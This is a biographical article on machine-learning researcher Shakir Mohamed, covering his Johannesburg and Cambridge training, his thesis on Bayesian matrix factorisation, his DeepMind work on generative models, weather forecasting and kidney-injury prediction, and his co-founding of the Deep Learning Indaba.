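# Shakir Mohamed: from Johannesburg and Cambridge to research director at Google DeepMind

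## Education in Johannesburg, Cambridge and Vancouver, 2002–2013

Shakir Mohamed is a South African machine-learning researcher and a Director of Research at Google DeepMind, the London AI laboratory he joined in 2013. He also co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, an organisation that works to strengthen AI research in Africa. His career is commonly described as starting in probabilistic machine learning, which uses probability to describe data, and later moving to sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions that shape it and are affected by it.

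### Wits, 2002–2007

In 2002 Mohamed left Lenasia, a township in the south of Johannesburg, to study engineering at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits). In the university's *Wits and the making of an AI global leader* (2026), he recalls first encountering the full diversity of South Africa there, along with its tensions. One of his lasting memories is of watching "the changes in the country playing out around you". The electrical engineering department gave him some stability amid these changes. He says the degree was broad enough to prepare him for work on machinery, high-voltage electronics, software or data science.

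Looking back, Mohamed most values the design training. It taught him to take a complicated problem "that might otherwise paralyse you" and cut it down until he could make visible progress and build on it. He thinks this shaped how he later approached AI. He was speaking to his old university as a successful graduate more than twenty years later, so his account is better evidence of how he understands his training now than of what he thought as a student. Still, his doctoral thesis fits the description fairly well, since it starts from one simple model and changes one part at a time.

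He finished his bachelor's degree in information engineering in 2005 with distinction, the Chancellor's Medal, the Bernard Price Prize and the gold medal of the Southern African Institute of Mining and Metallurgy. He stayed at Wits for a master's under Tshilidzi Marwala, an engineering professor there. His dissertation, *Dynamic Protein Classification* (2007), addressed a practical weakness in the software that biologists used to sort proteins into families. Knowledge about proteins keeps growing, but a classifier trained only once cannot incorporate new findings. Mohamed gave drug discovery as a main reason for classifying proteins well.

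In *An Adaptive Strategy for the Classification of G-Protein Coupled Receptors*, Mohamed, Rubin and Marwala (2007) classified a group of proteins that carry signals into cells and on which many medicines act. They used fuzzy ARTMAP, a kind of neural network that can add a category when a new example fits none of the existing ones. They selected several of these networks with an evolutionary search and combined their answers, reaching an accuracy of 83%. They describe fuzzy ARTMAP as comparable to the methods then in wide use, so its main advantage is its ability to keep learning.

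iAfrica reports that Mohamed worked for a year as a credit risk analyst at Nedbank, a South African bank, before leaving for Britain, but the report is unconfirmed and its timing is doubtful. He studied for his bachelor's degree from 2002 to 2005 and his master's from 2006 to 2007, then began his doctorate in 2007. This leaves no gap for the job, though he could have held it alongside the master's. Neither Wits University nor the Royal Society's short biography of him mentions it.

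### The Cambridge thesis

Marwala encouraged him to take a doctorate at Cambridge. A Commonwealth Scholarship paid for the move, and from 2007 Mohamed worked at St John's College under Zoubin Ghahramani, a specialist in probabilistic machine learning. Machine learning was still obscure. "If someone knew what machine learning was, that was amazing," Mohamed recalls in TIME's *Shakir Mohamed*. Early in his career, he also noticed how few researchers in the field came from Africa.

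In his thesis, *Generalised Bayesian Matrix Factorisation Models*, Mohamed (2011) set out to widen a family of statistical methods more than a century old. The thesis uses probabilistic models, which describe in terms of probabilities how data could have arisen, so that one can calculate with uncertainty. These models rely on latent variables, which nobody observes but which the analyst assumes will help to explain the data. One of his examples is a market survey that asked 2,218 people which of 21 brands of Scotch whisky they had bought in the past year. The answers form a table of 46,578 ones and zeroes. The survey did not record a taste for single malts or a wish to save money, but factors like these presumably influenced the purchases.

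Matrix factorisation gives each respondent a short list of numbers, the factors, and each brand a list of the same length, the weights. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives an approximate entry for one respondent and one brand. With two factors, a table of 2,218 rows and 2 columns multiplied by a table of 2 rows and 21 columns approximates the whole survey. In symbols, X ≈ VΘ, where X is the data, V holds the factors and Θ the weights. The two tables contain 4,478 numbers, about a tenth as many as the original.

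Older versions of this idea, such as principal components analysis, assume errors that follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which suits measurements that can take any value but fits a table of purchases badly. Suppose a respondent has the factors (1, −0.5) and a brand has the weights (2, 1). Their product is 1 × 2 + (−0.5) × 1 = 1.5, which is not a yes, a no or a probability. The generalised model therefore passes this number through a function chosen to match the type of data. For binary data this is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82, so the modelled chance that this person bought this brand is about 82%. For counts, the exponential function would turn 1.5 into an expected count of about 4.5. For ordinary real-valued data, the number would stay 1.5.

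One table can in principle mix all of these types, with a different distribution for each column, although Mohamed tested only one type at a time in that chapter. Researchers in psychometrics and machine learning had already made this generalisation, and he credits them. His contribution was to treat it in a fully Bayesian way.

Earlier methods had searched for the single pair of tables that fitted the data best. Mohamed wanted the posterior distribution, meaning the probabilities of the unknown quantities after taking the data into account. Bayes' theorem gives it as

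p(unknowns | data) = p(data | unknowns) × p(unknowns) / p(data).

The second term on the right, the prior, expresses what the analyst thinks is plausible before seeing the data. The analyst then makes predictions by averaging over all the settings of the factors and weights that remain plausible, which guards against relying too heavily on any one setting.

Mohamed showed why this mattered in an experiment with artificial data. He generated three random patterns of 16 bits, made 200 copies of each, flipped each bit with a probability of 0.1 and hid a tenth of the entries. As he allowed more factors, the best-fit method reproduced the visible data almost perfectly, but its predictions for the hidden entries were worse than random guessing because it assigned high probabilities to wrong values. The Bayesian version avoided this problem.

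p(data) is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible setting of thousands of unknown numbers. Most of these models have no formula for it, so Mohamed drew samples from the posterior with Hybrid (or Hamiltonian) Monte Carlo. This method treats the current setting of all the unknowns as a ball on a landscape that is low wherever the probability is high. It pushes the ball in a random direction, follows its path for a number of small steps, typically 50 in the thesis, and proposes the end point as the next sample. An accept-or-reject test corrects for errors in the simulated path. Over many rounds the samples come to reflect the posterior. To predict a missing entry, one computes a figure like the 0.82 above for each sample and takes the average.

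In the whisky survey, two factors were enough to separate the most popular brands from the rest and group the single malts together. Mohamed also identified clusters of respondents, including one that bought only Chivas Regal and Dewar's. However, rotating the factors and rotating the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data alone cannot determine which orientation is right. Mohamed acknowledges this and warns that inferred factors generally have no physical basis. The application he had in mind was targeted advertising, and the thesis treats respondents as people whose purchases one might predict or increase. It does not discuss what they might want from such a system, which is not unusual for a statistics thesis but differs from the concerns of his later writing on AI and society.

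### Sparse factors

The third chapter changes a different part of the model. In many problems, only a few of the many possible factors apply to any one case. For example, of all the proteins that can switch genes on and off, a handful may act directly on a given gene. An analyst who believes this wants sparse factors, most of which are at or near zero.

The popular way to get them was L1 regularisation, which penalises a model in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of its factors. It has efficient algorithms and a large body of theory, but the penalty shrinks every factor, including those needed to explain the data. Mohamed compared it with a Bayesian alternative, the spike-and-slab prior. Under this prior each factor is either exactly zero (the spike) or drawn from a broad distribution (the slab), and the model estimates from the data how often each case occurs. A nonzero factor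 can then be large without an L1 penalty shrinking it.

One test used word counts from 100 newsgroup articles and a vocabulary of 200 words. About 93% of the table was zero, and 1,436 entries were not. Mohamed counted the non-zero entries in each method's reconstruction:

| Factors allowed | L1 method | Spike-and-slab |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 475 ± 36 | 1446 ± 24 |
| 6 | 483 ± 57 | 1418 ± 29 |
| 8 | 592 ± 207 | 1400 ± 18 |
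| 10 | 934 ± 440 | 1367 ± 32 |

With five factors, the L1 method removed about two thirds of the words actually present. The spike-and-slab method came within 1% of the true number, though its count fell slowly as the number of factors increased. A correct total can hide errors about which entries are non-zero, so the method's better predictions of held-out entries are stronger evidence in its favour. It took about two and a half times as long to run, but it still predicted better when Mohamed limited it to the time the L1 method had needed, including the search for a suitable penalty.

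He was less sure about the assumption of sparsity. He asked whether experts on gene regulation really believe in exact zeroes, or whether sparsity is only a convenient way to explore the data. He would have preferred to test it as a hypothesis, but left that for future work. The last two technical chapters extend the framework to correlated binary data and to tables with more than two dimensions.

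### Vancouver, 2011–2013

After Cambridge, Mohamed went to the University of British Columbia on a junior research fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), with Nando de Freitas as his mentor. Two papers from this period address problems that his thesis left open.

In *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning*, Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani (2011) brought the comparison of sparse methods to a wider audience and claimed more sharply that L1 methods often predict dramatically worse than the alternatives. But on small patches of natural images, with 144 pixels each, all the methods did about equally well when the number of factors was low. The spike-and-slab pulled clearly ahead once the model had 192 factors, more than there were pixels. They also concede that the existing approaches would struggle with large data sets, and their own were small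 apart from the image patches.

The other paper, *Adaptive Hamiltonian and Riemann Manifold Monte Carlo Samplers* (Wang, Mohamed and de Freitas, 2013), concerned the sampler. Hybrid Monte Carlo has two settings, the step size and the number of steps, and Mohamed had acknowledged in his thesis that they could be hard to choose. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a distribution over just two strongly correlated variables. A step size of 0.16 with 40 steps worked well, but 50 steps of size 0.16 or 0.15 produced much less useful samples. The sampler accepted about 70% of its proposals in all three cases, so the acceptance rate, the usual guide to tuning, could not be used to identify the best setting.

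Wang and colleagues automated the search. They scored each setting by the average squared distance between successive samples, divided by the square root of the number of steps, which favours large moves but penalises the computing they require. They then used a statistical model of the scores to choose which setting to try next. Adjusting a sampler while it runs can spoil its results, so the algorithm makes changes less and less often. They proved that under this schedule the sampler still converges to the right distribution, provided that it is confined to a bounded region.

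On a model of financial volatility, the tuned sampler produced nearly twice as many effectively independent samples per step as the main alternative automatic method, measured on the variable each sampled worst. The gain over a human expert was smaller. On a text-classification task from a 2003 competition, the expert's hand-tuned sampler had an error of 5.1%, and the eight neural networks that Wang and colleagues trained averaged 4.98%. A majority vote among the eight cut the error to 3.55%, below the winning entry's 3.9%, but most of that improvement came from the voting.

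Better tuning made sampling easier to use, but it still took a lot of computation. Mohamed had already described an alternative in his thesis, variational inference, which replaces a posterior that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. He noted there that other researchers had applied it to models like his and matched his sampler's accuracy, sometimes in far less time. He later relied on it for the generative models he worked on in London after joining DeepMind, then a small startup, in 2013.

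## Generative models and weather forecasting at DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a year after Mohamed joined. His best-known early work there was on generative models, which learn the distribution of their data and can produce new examples from it. The work addressed a problem left over from his thesis, the amount of computation needed to find a posterior.

### Training a model that contains a random step

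In *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014), Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra built generative models out of neural networks. To make an image, the model draws random numbers, passes them through a network, adds more noise and repeats this for each layer until it produces the pixels. The random numbers are latent variables, like the factors in the thesis. With one layer and a linear function in place of the network, the model reduces to factor analysis, which is closely related to the methods Mohamed had generalised at Cambridge.

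Generating an image this way is easy. It is much harder to work backwards and find which latent values z probably lie behind a given image x. Rezende and colleagues used variational inference, with a Gaussian q(z | x) standing in for the true posterior. Nobody can measure the distance to an unknown posterior directly, but there is a quantity one can estimate that does the same job:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

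The left-hand side is the log of the probability that the model gives to the image, which is too hard to compute. The first term on the right draws latent values from q and averages how well they account for the image. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior p(z) and stops q from fitting each image too tightly. The right-hand side never exceeds the left, so it is a lower bound. The gap between the two sides equals the divergence of q from the true posterior, so adjusting q to raise the bound also brings q closer to the posterior. Rezende and colleagues adjusted q and the generative model together.

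They also trained a second network, the recognition model, so that they didn't have to fit a separate q to every image. The model takes an image and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable. After training, a single pass gives an approximate posterior for a new image, whereas the sampler in the thesis needed many rounds.

Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would alter the objective. Backpropagation computes them by working backwards through the chain of calculations. A random draw from q breaks this chain. If the computer draws z = 1.2 from a distribution with mean 1, the result is only a number, and nothing in it shows how it would have differed had the mean been slightly larger. The remedy is to write the draw as

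z = μ + σε,

where ε comes from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All the randomness now sits in ε, which does not depend on anything the network has to learn, and z is an ordinary function of μ and σ.

If the quantity of interest is f(z) = z², with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and the computer draws ε = 0.4, then z = 1.2. The derivative of z² is 2z, and z rises one for one with μ, so the estimated gradient for μ is 2.4. The exact gradient is 2, because the average of z² is μ² + σ², and its derivative with respect to μ is 2μ. Each draw gives an estimate of 2 + ε, and since ε averages zero, the estimates average to 2 over many draws.

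Other methods, such as REINFORCE, also gave the right answer on average. REINFORCE multiplies f(z) by a factor that reflects how a shift in μ would have changed the chance of drawing that z. In the example, its estimate from the same draw is about 1.15. Its estimates also average 2, but their variance is 21.75, compared with 1 for the new method, so it would need about 22 times as many draws to be equally precise. Rezende and colleagues showed that the variance of REINFORCE can rise in proportion to the number of latent variables, while that of their own estimator stays below a fixed limit. However, their estimator works only for continuous latent variables, while REINFORCE can also handle discrete ones.

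On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their best model had an average negative log probability of 86.60 on unseen digits, where lower is better. Factor analysis scored 106.00, and wake-sleep, an older method for training such networks, scored 91.3. The best rival they listed scored 84.55, and they called their own result competitive. The model could also fill in digits missing 80% of their pixels. When the remaining pixels were ambiguous, it moved between plausible answers, for example turning a 9 into a 7.

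Mohamed and his colleagues share the credit for this method with Kingma and Welling, who independently arrived at much the same one. Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* appeared in December 2013, a month before the DeepMind paper, and gave the combination of the two networks its usual name, the variational autoencoder. Rezende and colleagues describe the two projects as simultaneous, and each paper cites the other. Mohamed and his colleagues also traced the gradient rules for Gaussians to theorems from 1958 and 1964.

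A Gaussian q can fit the true posterior badly, and simple approximations like this tend to understate uncertainty. In *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows* (2015), Rezende and Mohamed therefore started from a simple distribution and transformed it into a more complicated one with a chain of reversible functions. When such a function f turns z into z′ = f(z), the density changes according to q(z′) = q(z) |det ∂f/∂z|⁻¹. The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around z. If f doubles a single variable, the determinant is 2 and the density halves, because the same probability now covers twice the range. For a general function of D variables, the determinant takes on the order of D³ steps to compute, so they chose functions for which it takes only about D. They applied a principle from earlier work by Tabak and others to variational inference. In *Improved Variational Inference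 with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016), Kingma, Salimans and colleagues proposed another kind of flow, which they said scaled well to large numbers of latent variables, unlike the earlier ones. By 2019 there was enough work on flows for Mohamed to co-write a long review, *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019).

### Forecasting rain

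Mohamed's main applied work with generative models was in nowcasting rainfall, which means forecasting it up to two hours ahead. *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) had 20 authors, from DeepMind, the Met Office (Britain's national weather service) and two universities. Mohamed was listed last, a place that by convention usually goes to the senior researcher.

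Physical simulations of the atmosphere do poorly over so short a period, partly because they need time to settle after they start. Forecasters therefore relied on methods such as PySTEPS, which uses recent radar images to estimate how the rain is moving, projects that motion forward and adds random variations to represent uncertainty. This approach works badly for convective showers, which can form or die out within an hour.

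Neural networks trained on radar had begun to predict light rain more accurately, but their forecasts grew blurrier the further ahead the networks predicted. To see why, suppose a shower of 10 mm an hour is equally likely to reach village A or village B, and a network must give the one forecast with the smallest average squared error. If it puts the whole shower over A, its error is zero half the time and 10² + 10² = 200 otherwise, for an average of 100. If it forecasts 5 mm an hour for both villages, its error is always 5² + 5² = 50. The second forecast scores better, but it describes weather that will not happen and hides the heavy rain that a flood forecaster needs to know about.

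A generative model can instead produce several sharp forecasts, some with the shower over A and others with it over B. DGMR, the model in this study, takes four radar maps covering the previous 20 minutes and a set of random numbers, and generates 18 maps covering the next 90 minutes. Different random numbers give different possible futures. These numbers are latent variables, as in the 2014 paper, but the team used a generative adversarial network rather than a variational bound to train DGMR. The generator was trained to produce maps that other networks would mistake for real radar. One of these networks examined single maps, which discouraged blurring. Another examined sequences and penalised jumpy motion. With these two alone, the forecasts were only about as accurate as assuming that the rain would stay where it was, so the team added a third term that penalised differences between the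 real rainfall and the average of several generated forecasts.

The data came from a network of more than 15 radars covering 99% of the UK, with a reading for every square kilometre every five minutes. The team trained the model on data from 2016–2018 and tested it on data from 2019. About 89% of the grid cells contained no rain and fewer than 0.4% had more than 4 mm an hour, so the team selected training examples to include more heavy rain. The model could produce a forecast for the whole country in just over a second.

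Their first test, the critical success index, divides the number of times a forecast correctly places rain above a given threshold by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. DGMR and two other neural networks all beat PySTEPS on it, and the three scored about the same, even though the other two blurred heavily. A second test compared the amount of fine detail in the forecasts with that in real radar. At 90 minutes ahead, the other two networks had effective resolutions of 32 km and 16 km, while DGMR and PySTEPS kept the variability of the original data. A third test scored the forecast probabilities, which only one of the other two networks produced. That network performed similarly to DGMR and PySTEPS for single grid cells but worse over larger areas. DGMR also did best in a simple economic model of someone deciding whether to pay for protection against heavy rain.

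Because no single score could settle the matter, the team asked 56 meteorologists from the Met Office's round-the-clock operations centre to compare the forecasts. Each ranked 20 cases, ten of medium rain and ten of heavy rain, and no two people received the same set. For each case, they saw the radar at the start, the rain that followed, and unlabelled forecasts from DGMR, PySTEPS and one of the rival networks in random order. They put DGMR first in 89% of the medium-rain cases and 90% of the heavy-rain cases, with 95% confidence intervals of 86–92% and 87–92%. All 56 also judged three difficult cases that the chief meteorologist had picked independently of the research team. In one case, 93% ranked DGMR first, and in each of the other two, 73% did.

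This is strong evidence that working forecasters preferred DGMR's output, but weaker evidence that they would make better decisions with it. They judged past events knowing the outcome, and saw only one forecast from each method, so the comparison could not test how good DGMR's probabilities were. An earlier version of the paper, from April 2021, reported that DGMR's forecasts varied too little compared with those of PySTEPS, so DGMR understated uncertainty. The published version corrected this by adding more randomness, but the meteorologists had judged the uncorrected forecasts.

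The researchers interviewed ten of the participants and concluded that visual realism had not swayed them. In a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, Mohamed (2023) quoted one who liked forecasts to look "slightly realistic even if they're not in the right place", in order to apply some knowledge of physics to them. That is a sensible reason to value realism, but it suggests that the rankings measured realism as well as accuracy. The meteorologists who preferred another method complained that heavy rain faded from DGMR's forecasts by 90 minutes and that DGMR struggled with isolated showers. Mohamed also acknowledged in the keynote that most of the world lacks the radar DGMR depends on.

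Other groups have since built on this approach. According to *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences* (2026), a review of the field, later systems reduced unnatural motion by including wind data, and MetNet-3 added readings from weather stations. *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (2023) focused on the heaviest rain.

### Global forecasts

Mohamed had a smaller part in DeepMind's work on forecasting the whole atmosphere days ahead. He was 17th of 18 authors on *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), and seven others shared first authorship for equal contributions. GraphCast takes the current state of the weather and the state six hours earlier, predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input to forecast further ahead. Each state has 227 variables at about a million points on the globe. DeepMind trained the model on 39 years of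 reanalysis data, which reconstruct past weather by combining a forecasting model with observations.

GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised AI chip. It beat HRES, the best single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. Unlike a generative model, it produced only one forecast, and training on squared error made that forecast blurry, as it had with the earlier nowcasting networks. Because squared error rewards blurring, Lam and colleagues repeated the comparison after blurring both sets of forecasts by whatever amount most improved their scores. GraphCast still beat HRES on 88.0% of the combinations, so blurring explains little of its lead.

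Its successor, GenCast, returned to probabilistic forecasts. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), on which Mohamed was ninth of 12 authors, describes how GenCast generates each forecast with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. The model starts from pure noise and uses the two previous weather states to refine it in steps into a plausible state 12 hours ahead. It makes 30 such predictions in a row to produce a 15-day forecast, which takes about eight minutes. Starting again from different noise produces another possible forecast, and many of these form an ensemble.

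Price and colleagues compared 50-member GenCast ensembles with ENS, the ECMWF's 50-member ensemble and then the leading system of its kind. GenCast was significantly better on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, and the spread of its forecasts matched the size of its errors about as well as it did for ENS. They caution that the targets are not independent, because weather variables depend on one another. They left rainfall out of the main results because they did not trust the rainfall data.

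Newer models had overtaken GenCast by 2026. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used GenCast as its baseline and introduced an alternative to diffusion that needs only one run of the network per step. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that WeatherNext Cyclones, a system built on this alternative, beat GenCast on 99.8% of targets and ENS on 99.2%. Its average error in predicting a tropical cyclone's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ENS. Google has published the system's forecasts in real time since June 2025. Mohamed is not among the 2026 paper's 32 authors, though several of his GenCast co-authors are.

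ArchesWeatherGen, a model from researchers in France, Germany and the United States that needs less computing power than DeepMind's, also beat ENS on all the main variables of a standard benchmark, according to Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ArchesWeatherGen*. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2026) tested GenCast on four-month forecasts, far beyond the 15 days for which DeepMind designed it. The older methods are still needed. WeatherNext Cyclones starts each forecast from the ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, and Mohamed said in his 2023 keynote that he did not see machine learning as a replacement for physical simulation.

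### Predicting kidney injury

Before the weather papers, Mohamed was the last of 27 authors on a medical study, *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues, 2019). It used a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's record in chronological order, to predict sudden loss of kidney function. Among hospital inpatients, the network predicted 55.8% of all episodes up to 48 hours ahead, and 90.2% of those that went on to require dialysis, with two false alerts for every true one. These figures come from past records, and the study did not test whether the alerts would help patients. All 703,782 patients had used the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2015, according to a later review, *Artificial intelligence and predictive models for early detection of acute kidney injury*. American veterans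 are overwhelmingly men, so the results are a poor guide to the network's accuracy for women. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) notes that few models of this kind have been tested enough on patients from other hospitals or under realistic conditions.

### From research scientist to director

Mohamed was a staff research scientist at DeepMind in 2017. An undated biography on the TWIML podcast's website calls him a senior staff research scientist and says that he leads the Deep Learning Indaba, which dates it to 2017 or later. By 2023 he was a research director, the title TIME used when it named him among the 100 most influential people in AI. His 2017 title shows that he did not become a director soon after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, although iAfrica's statement that he has "since led research" could give that impression.

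The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society, says that Mohamed, as a research director, leads work in generative models, healthcare and environment, and ethics and diversity. The Royal Society also lists education, participation and responsibility among his subjects. Piotr Mirowski, who co-wrote the nowcasting study, says on his website that he belonged to both Mohamed's and Raia Hadsell's teams and that his work included weather and climate forecasting. Mohamed therefore managed researchers as well as writing papers, but these short biographies do not show how he divided his time.

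His job covered both technical and social subjects. In the 2023 keynote he urged the field to do more sociotechnical research, but he also argued that probabilistic machine learning should remain "a core investment area", using the rainfall work as his main evidence.

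## The Deep Learning Indaba, conference leadership and a proposal for African AI testing

Mohamed did much of his work on institutions outside DeepMind. The longest-running example is the Deep Learning Indaba, which he and seven other researchers started in 2017. "Indaba" is a Zulu word for a gathering.

### How the Indaba began

South Africans working in machine learning had talked for some time about bringing one of the field's large conferences to South Africa. Mohamed and Ulrich Paquet, a South African colleague at DeepMind, discussed the idea again at the end of 2016 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. In an interview for Engelbrecht's *The Deep Learning Indaba Report*, Paquet recalls that they decided to "make something happen in 2017".

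They decided against a big foreign conference. Paquet objected that visitors "parachute in and out" without investing in education, and he thought a summer school would do more for local researchers. In February 2017 Mohamed asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, for funding. Hassabis was supportive, and planning began.

Benjamin Rosman of South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) joined early that year. Stephan Gouws, a research scientist at Google, suggested the name. The other organisers were Vukosi Marivate and Nyalleng Moorosi, also of the CSIR, Willie Brink of Stellenbosch University and Richard Klein of Wits. All eight organised the first meeting, though TIME mentions only Mohamed as a founder and Wits University mentions only Mohamed and Rosman.

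The organisers could justify the Indaba by pointing out that no paper accepted at NIPS in 2016, or in the previous ten years, had an author from an African research institution. American institutions had more than 1,000 authors at the 2016 conference. In *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, the organisers' report on the first Indaba, Mohamed (2017) acknowledged that counting authors this way was a crude measure. It covered one conference, ignored rejected papers and left out Africans working elsewhere, such as Mohamed himself. He also noted that India had no accepted papers in 2006 but had since reached an average of about 20 authors a year, so a country's position could change.

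### The first meeting

In its first announcement, the Deep Learning Indaba (2017) described a series of master classes for South African researchers and promised full support for 50 students. Almost 750 people applied. The organisers took the largest lecture hall they could find, and the Indaba ran at Wits from 10 to 15 September 2017.

Mohamed puts attendance at almost 300, from 22 African countries and 33 African research institutions. Engelbrecht, who was there, estimates about 300 people but says they came from more than 30 African countries. Paquet says "more than 20" in the same article. The organisers had the registration data, so 22 is probably right. Engelbrecht may have confused countries with institutions.

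The lectures started with the foundations of machine learning and reached current research by the end of the week. Each main topic had a practical session in which students wrote and tested their own code. The 18 speakers arranged their own travel funding. Students presented 157 posters, on subjects ranging from malaria diagnosis to prime numbers, and 37 of them won prizes, including two trips to NIPS.

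The budget was R1.59 million, or about $118,000, and events and catering took 72% of it. Students paid no registration fee. The organisers also covered travel and accommodation for 70 students, although the report's breakdown by nationality adds up to 80. Most were South African, because the organisers could not afford many fares from further away.

Feedback on the organisers' five-point survey was positive overall, and one participant wrote that the week had convinced them to do a PhD. But another said that not everyone knew how to make the most of the event, and an academic wanted to meet more academics. Women made up 26% of attendees, a larger share than among applicants. Mohamed conceded that the tight timetable had stopped the organisers from fully using the selection process to correct racial imbalances.

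### IndabaX and the growth of the network

More than half of the applicants in 2017 did not get a place. The organisers responded by creating IndabaX, a programme of smaller meetings that local groups run in their own countries. The first took place in spring 2018. Teams apply with a plan for content, outreach, budget and inclusion, and the Indaba contributes a grant, which averaged about $2,000 in 2025. Some meetings last one day, while others run for several days and include programming competitions.

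TIME counted 36 countries with IndabaX meetings in 2023. The Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 countries selected to host one in 2025, but three of the meetings did not take place for organisational or financial reasons. The remaining 44 drew about 6,000 people in total, six times as many as the main meeting that year. Some IndabaX meetings have become research venues. *Proceedings of IndabaX Nigeria 2026* (2026), for example, includes work by Tenga and Kholief on medical triage in Lingala, a language of Central Africa.

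The main meeting has grown too:

| | Johannesburg, 2017 | Kigali, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | almost 750 | 2,974 |
| Attending in person | almost 300 | 988 |
| African countries represented | 22 | 43 or 47 |
| Travel grants | 70 | 390 |
| Research posters | 157 | 277 |
| Women | 26% | 40% or 44% |

Where the table gives two figures for 2025, both come from the impact report. The growth was not steady. According to the University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona*, 650 people attended the second Indaba, at Stellenbosch in 2018, and the 2024 meeting in Senegal was about the same size. In 2025 the Indaba published its first full set of peer-reviewed papers, accepting 19 of about 95 submissions. The organisers acknowledged problems at the larger event, including long queues for food and low attendance at some keynotes.

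The latest meeting took place at Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos from 2 to 7 August 2026. Its theme was "Sovereign Intelligence", which the Deep Learning Indaba defines as Africa's ability to build, steward and understand its own systems and data. It was the eighth Indaba, since the Deep Learning Indaba (2026) lists seven earlier ones, with none in 2020 or 2021, though some participants called it the ninth.

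The 2027 meeting will return to Wits for the tenth anniversary. From 2028, countries will bid to host the Indaba, according to Marivate's *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* (2026).

### What came out of it

Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on language technology for African languages, is the best evidence that the Indaba has had a lasting effect. It started as a workshop at the Indaba, and Masakhane's own languages hub also traces the idea to the meeting. Groups working on computer vision, climate and health began in the same way. Language technology for African languages remains badly neglected. In a 2025 study that the Indaba highlights in its impact report, Hussen and colleagues examined 20 language models and found that they supported only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

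The Indaba's link with Lelapa AI, a company that also makes software for African languages, is weaker. TIME reports that past Indabas brought together people who later co-founded the company. But Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Masakhane and the Indaba, and he might have started the company anyway.

Devon Jarvis, a runner-up in the awards that the Deep Learning Indaba (2026) gave that year, began learning machine learning as a volunteer at the 2017 meeting. He has since completed a doctorate and set up one of Africa's first computational neuroscience laboratories.

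Stories like this do not show how many careers the Indaba changed. In 2025, participants who answered its survey gave it 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their ideas about future study or careers, but these were motivated people who had applied and won a place. Comparing them with similar applicants among the roughly 2,000 turned away that year would be more informative. The Indaba admits that it had not systematically gathered evidence of long-term outcomes and now plans to survey participants after six and twelve months.

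The Indaba also does not account for all the growth in African AI since 2017. Data Science Africa, which runs a summer school and workshop, was already in its third year when the Indaba began. The University of Pretoria's account of the Indaba also mentions Google's AI laboratory in Ghana and Microsoft's engineering offices in Nigeria and Kenya, but gives no evidence that the meetings led to them.

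### Money from technology companies

The Deep Learning Indaba, which wants Africans to shape AI for themselves, has relied on foreign technology companies from the start. DeepMind was the largest sponsor in 2017, when two of the eight organisers worked there and another worked at Google. Gershgorn (2019) reported in the OneZero article *Africa Is Building an A.I. Industry That Doesn’t Look Like Silicon Valley* that large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, were contributing roughly $300,000 by 2019, and that 11 of the 34 sponsors were American companies.

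Mohamed wrote in 2017 that the amount of foreign money and the number of speakers from foreign companies could make students think they had to emigrate to have a career that mattered. He proposed a larger careers fair with more African employers, and argued that training enough people would eventually ease worries about a brain drain. Marivate told Gershgorn of the need to "build African machine learning in our image", but this aim did not resolve the concern about foreign money.

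The Indaba had 38 major donors in 2025, including foundations, governments and African companies. The largest provided less than 15% of the budget, so the Indaba could survive the loss of any one of them. Having many donors is less reassuring about the influence of the industry as a whole. Google and Google DeepMind are also listed as separate donors, so their combined share could be above 15%.

Google's staff also help run the Indaba. Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026* (2026) lists their roles at the Lagos meeting, including chairing sponsorship and awards, and names Mohamed and Paquet as trustees. It also lists a workshop on building AI agents in Africa without depending on the leading companies' models, so sponsorship has not kept that subject off the programme. It is harder to know what the organisers might have done with funding from other sources.

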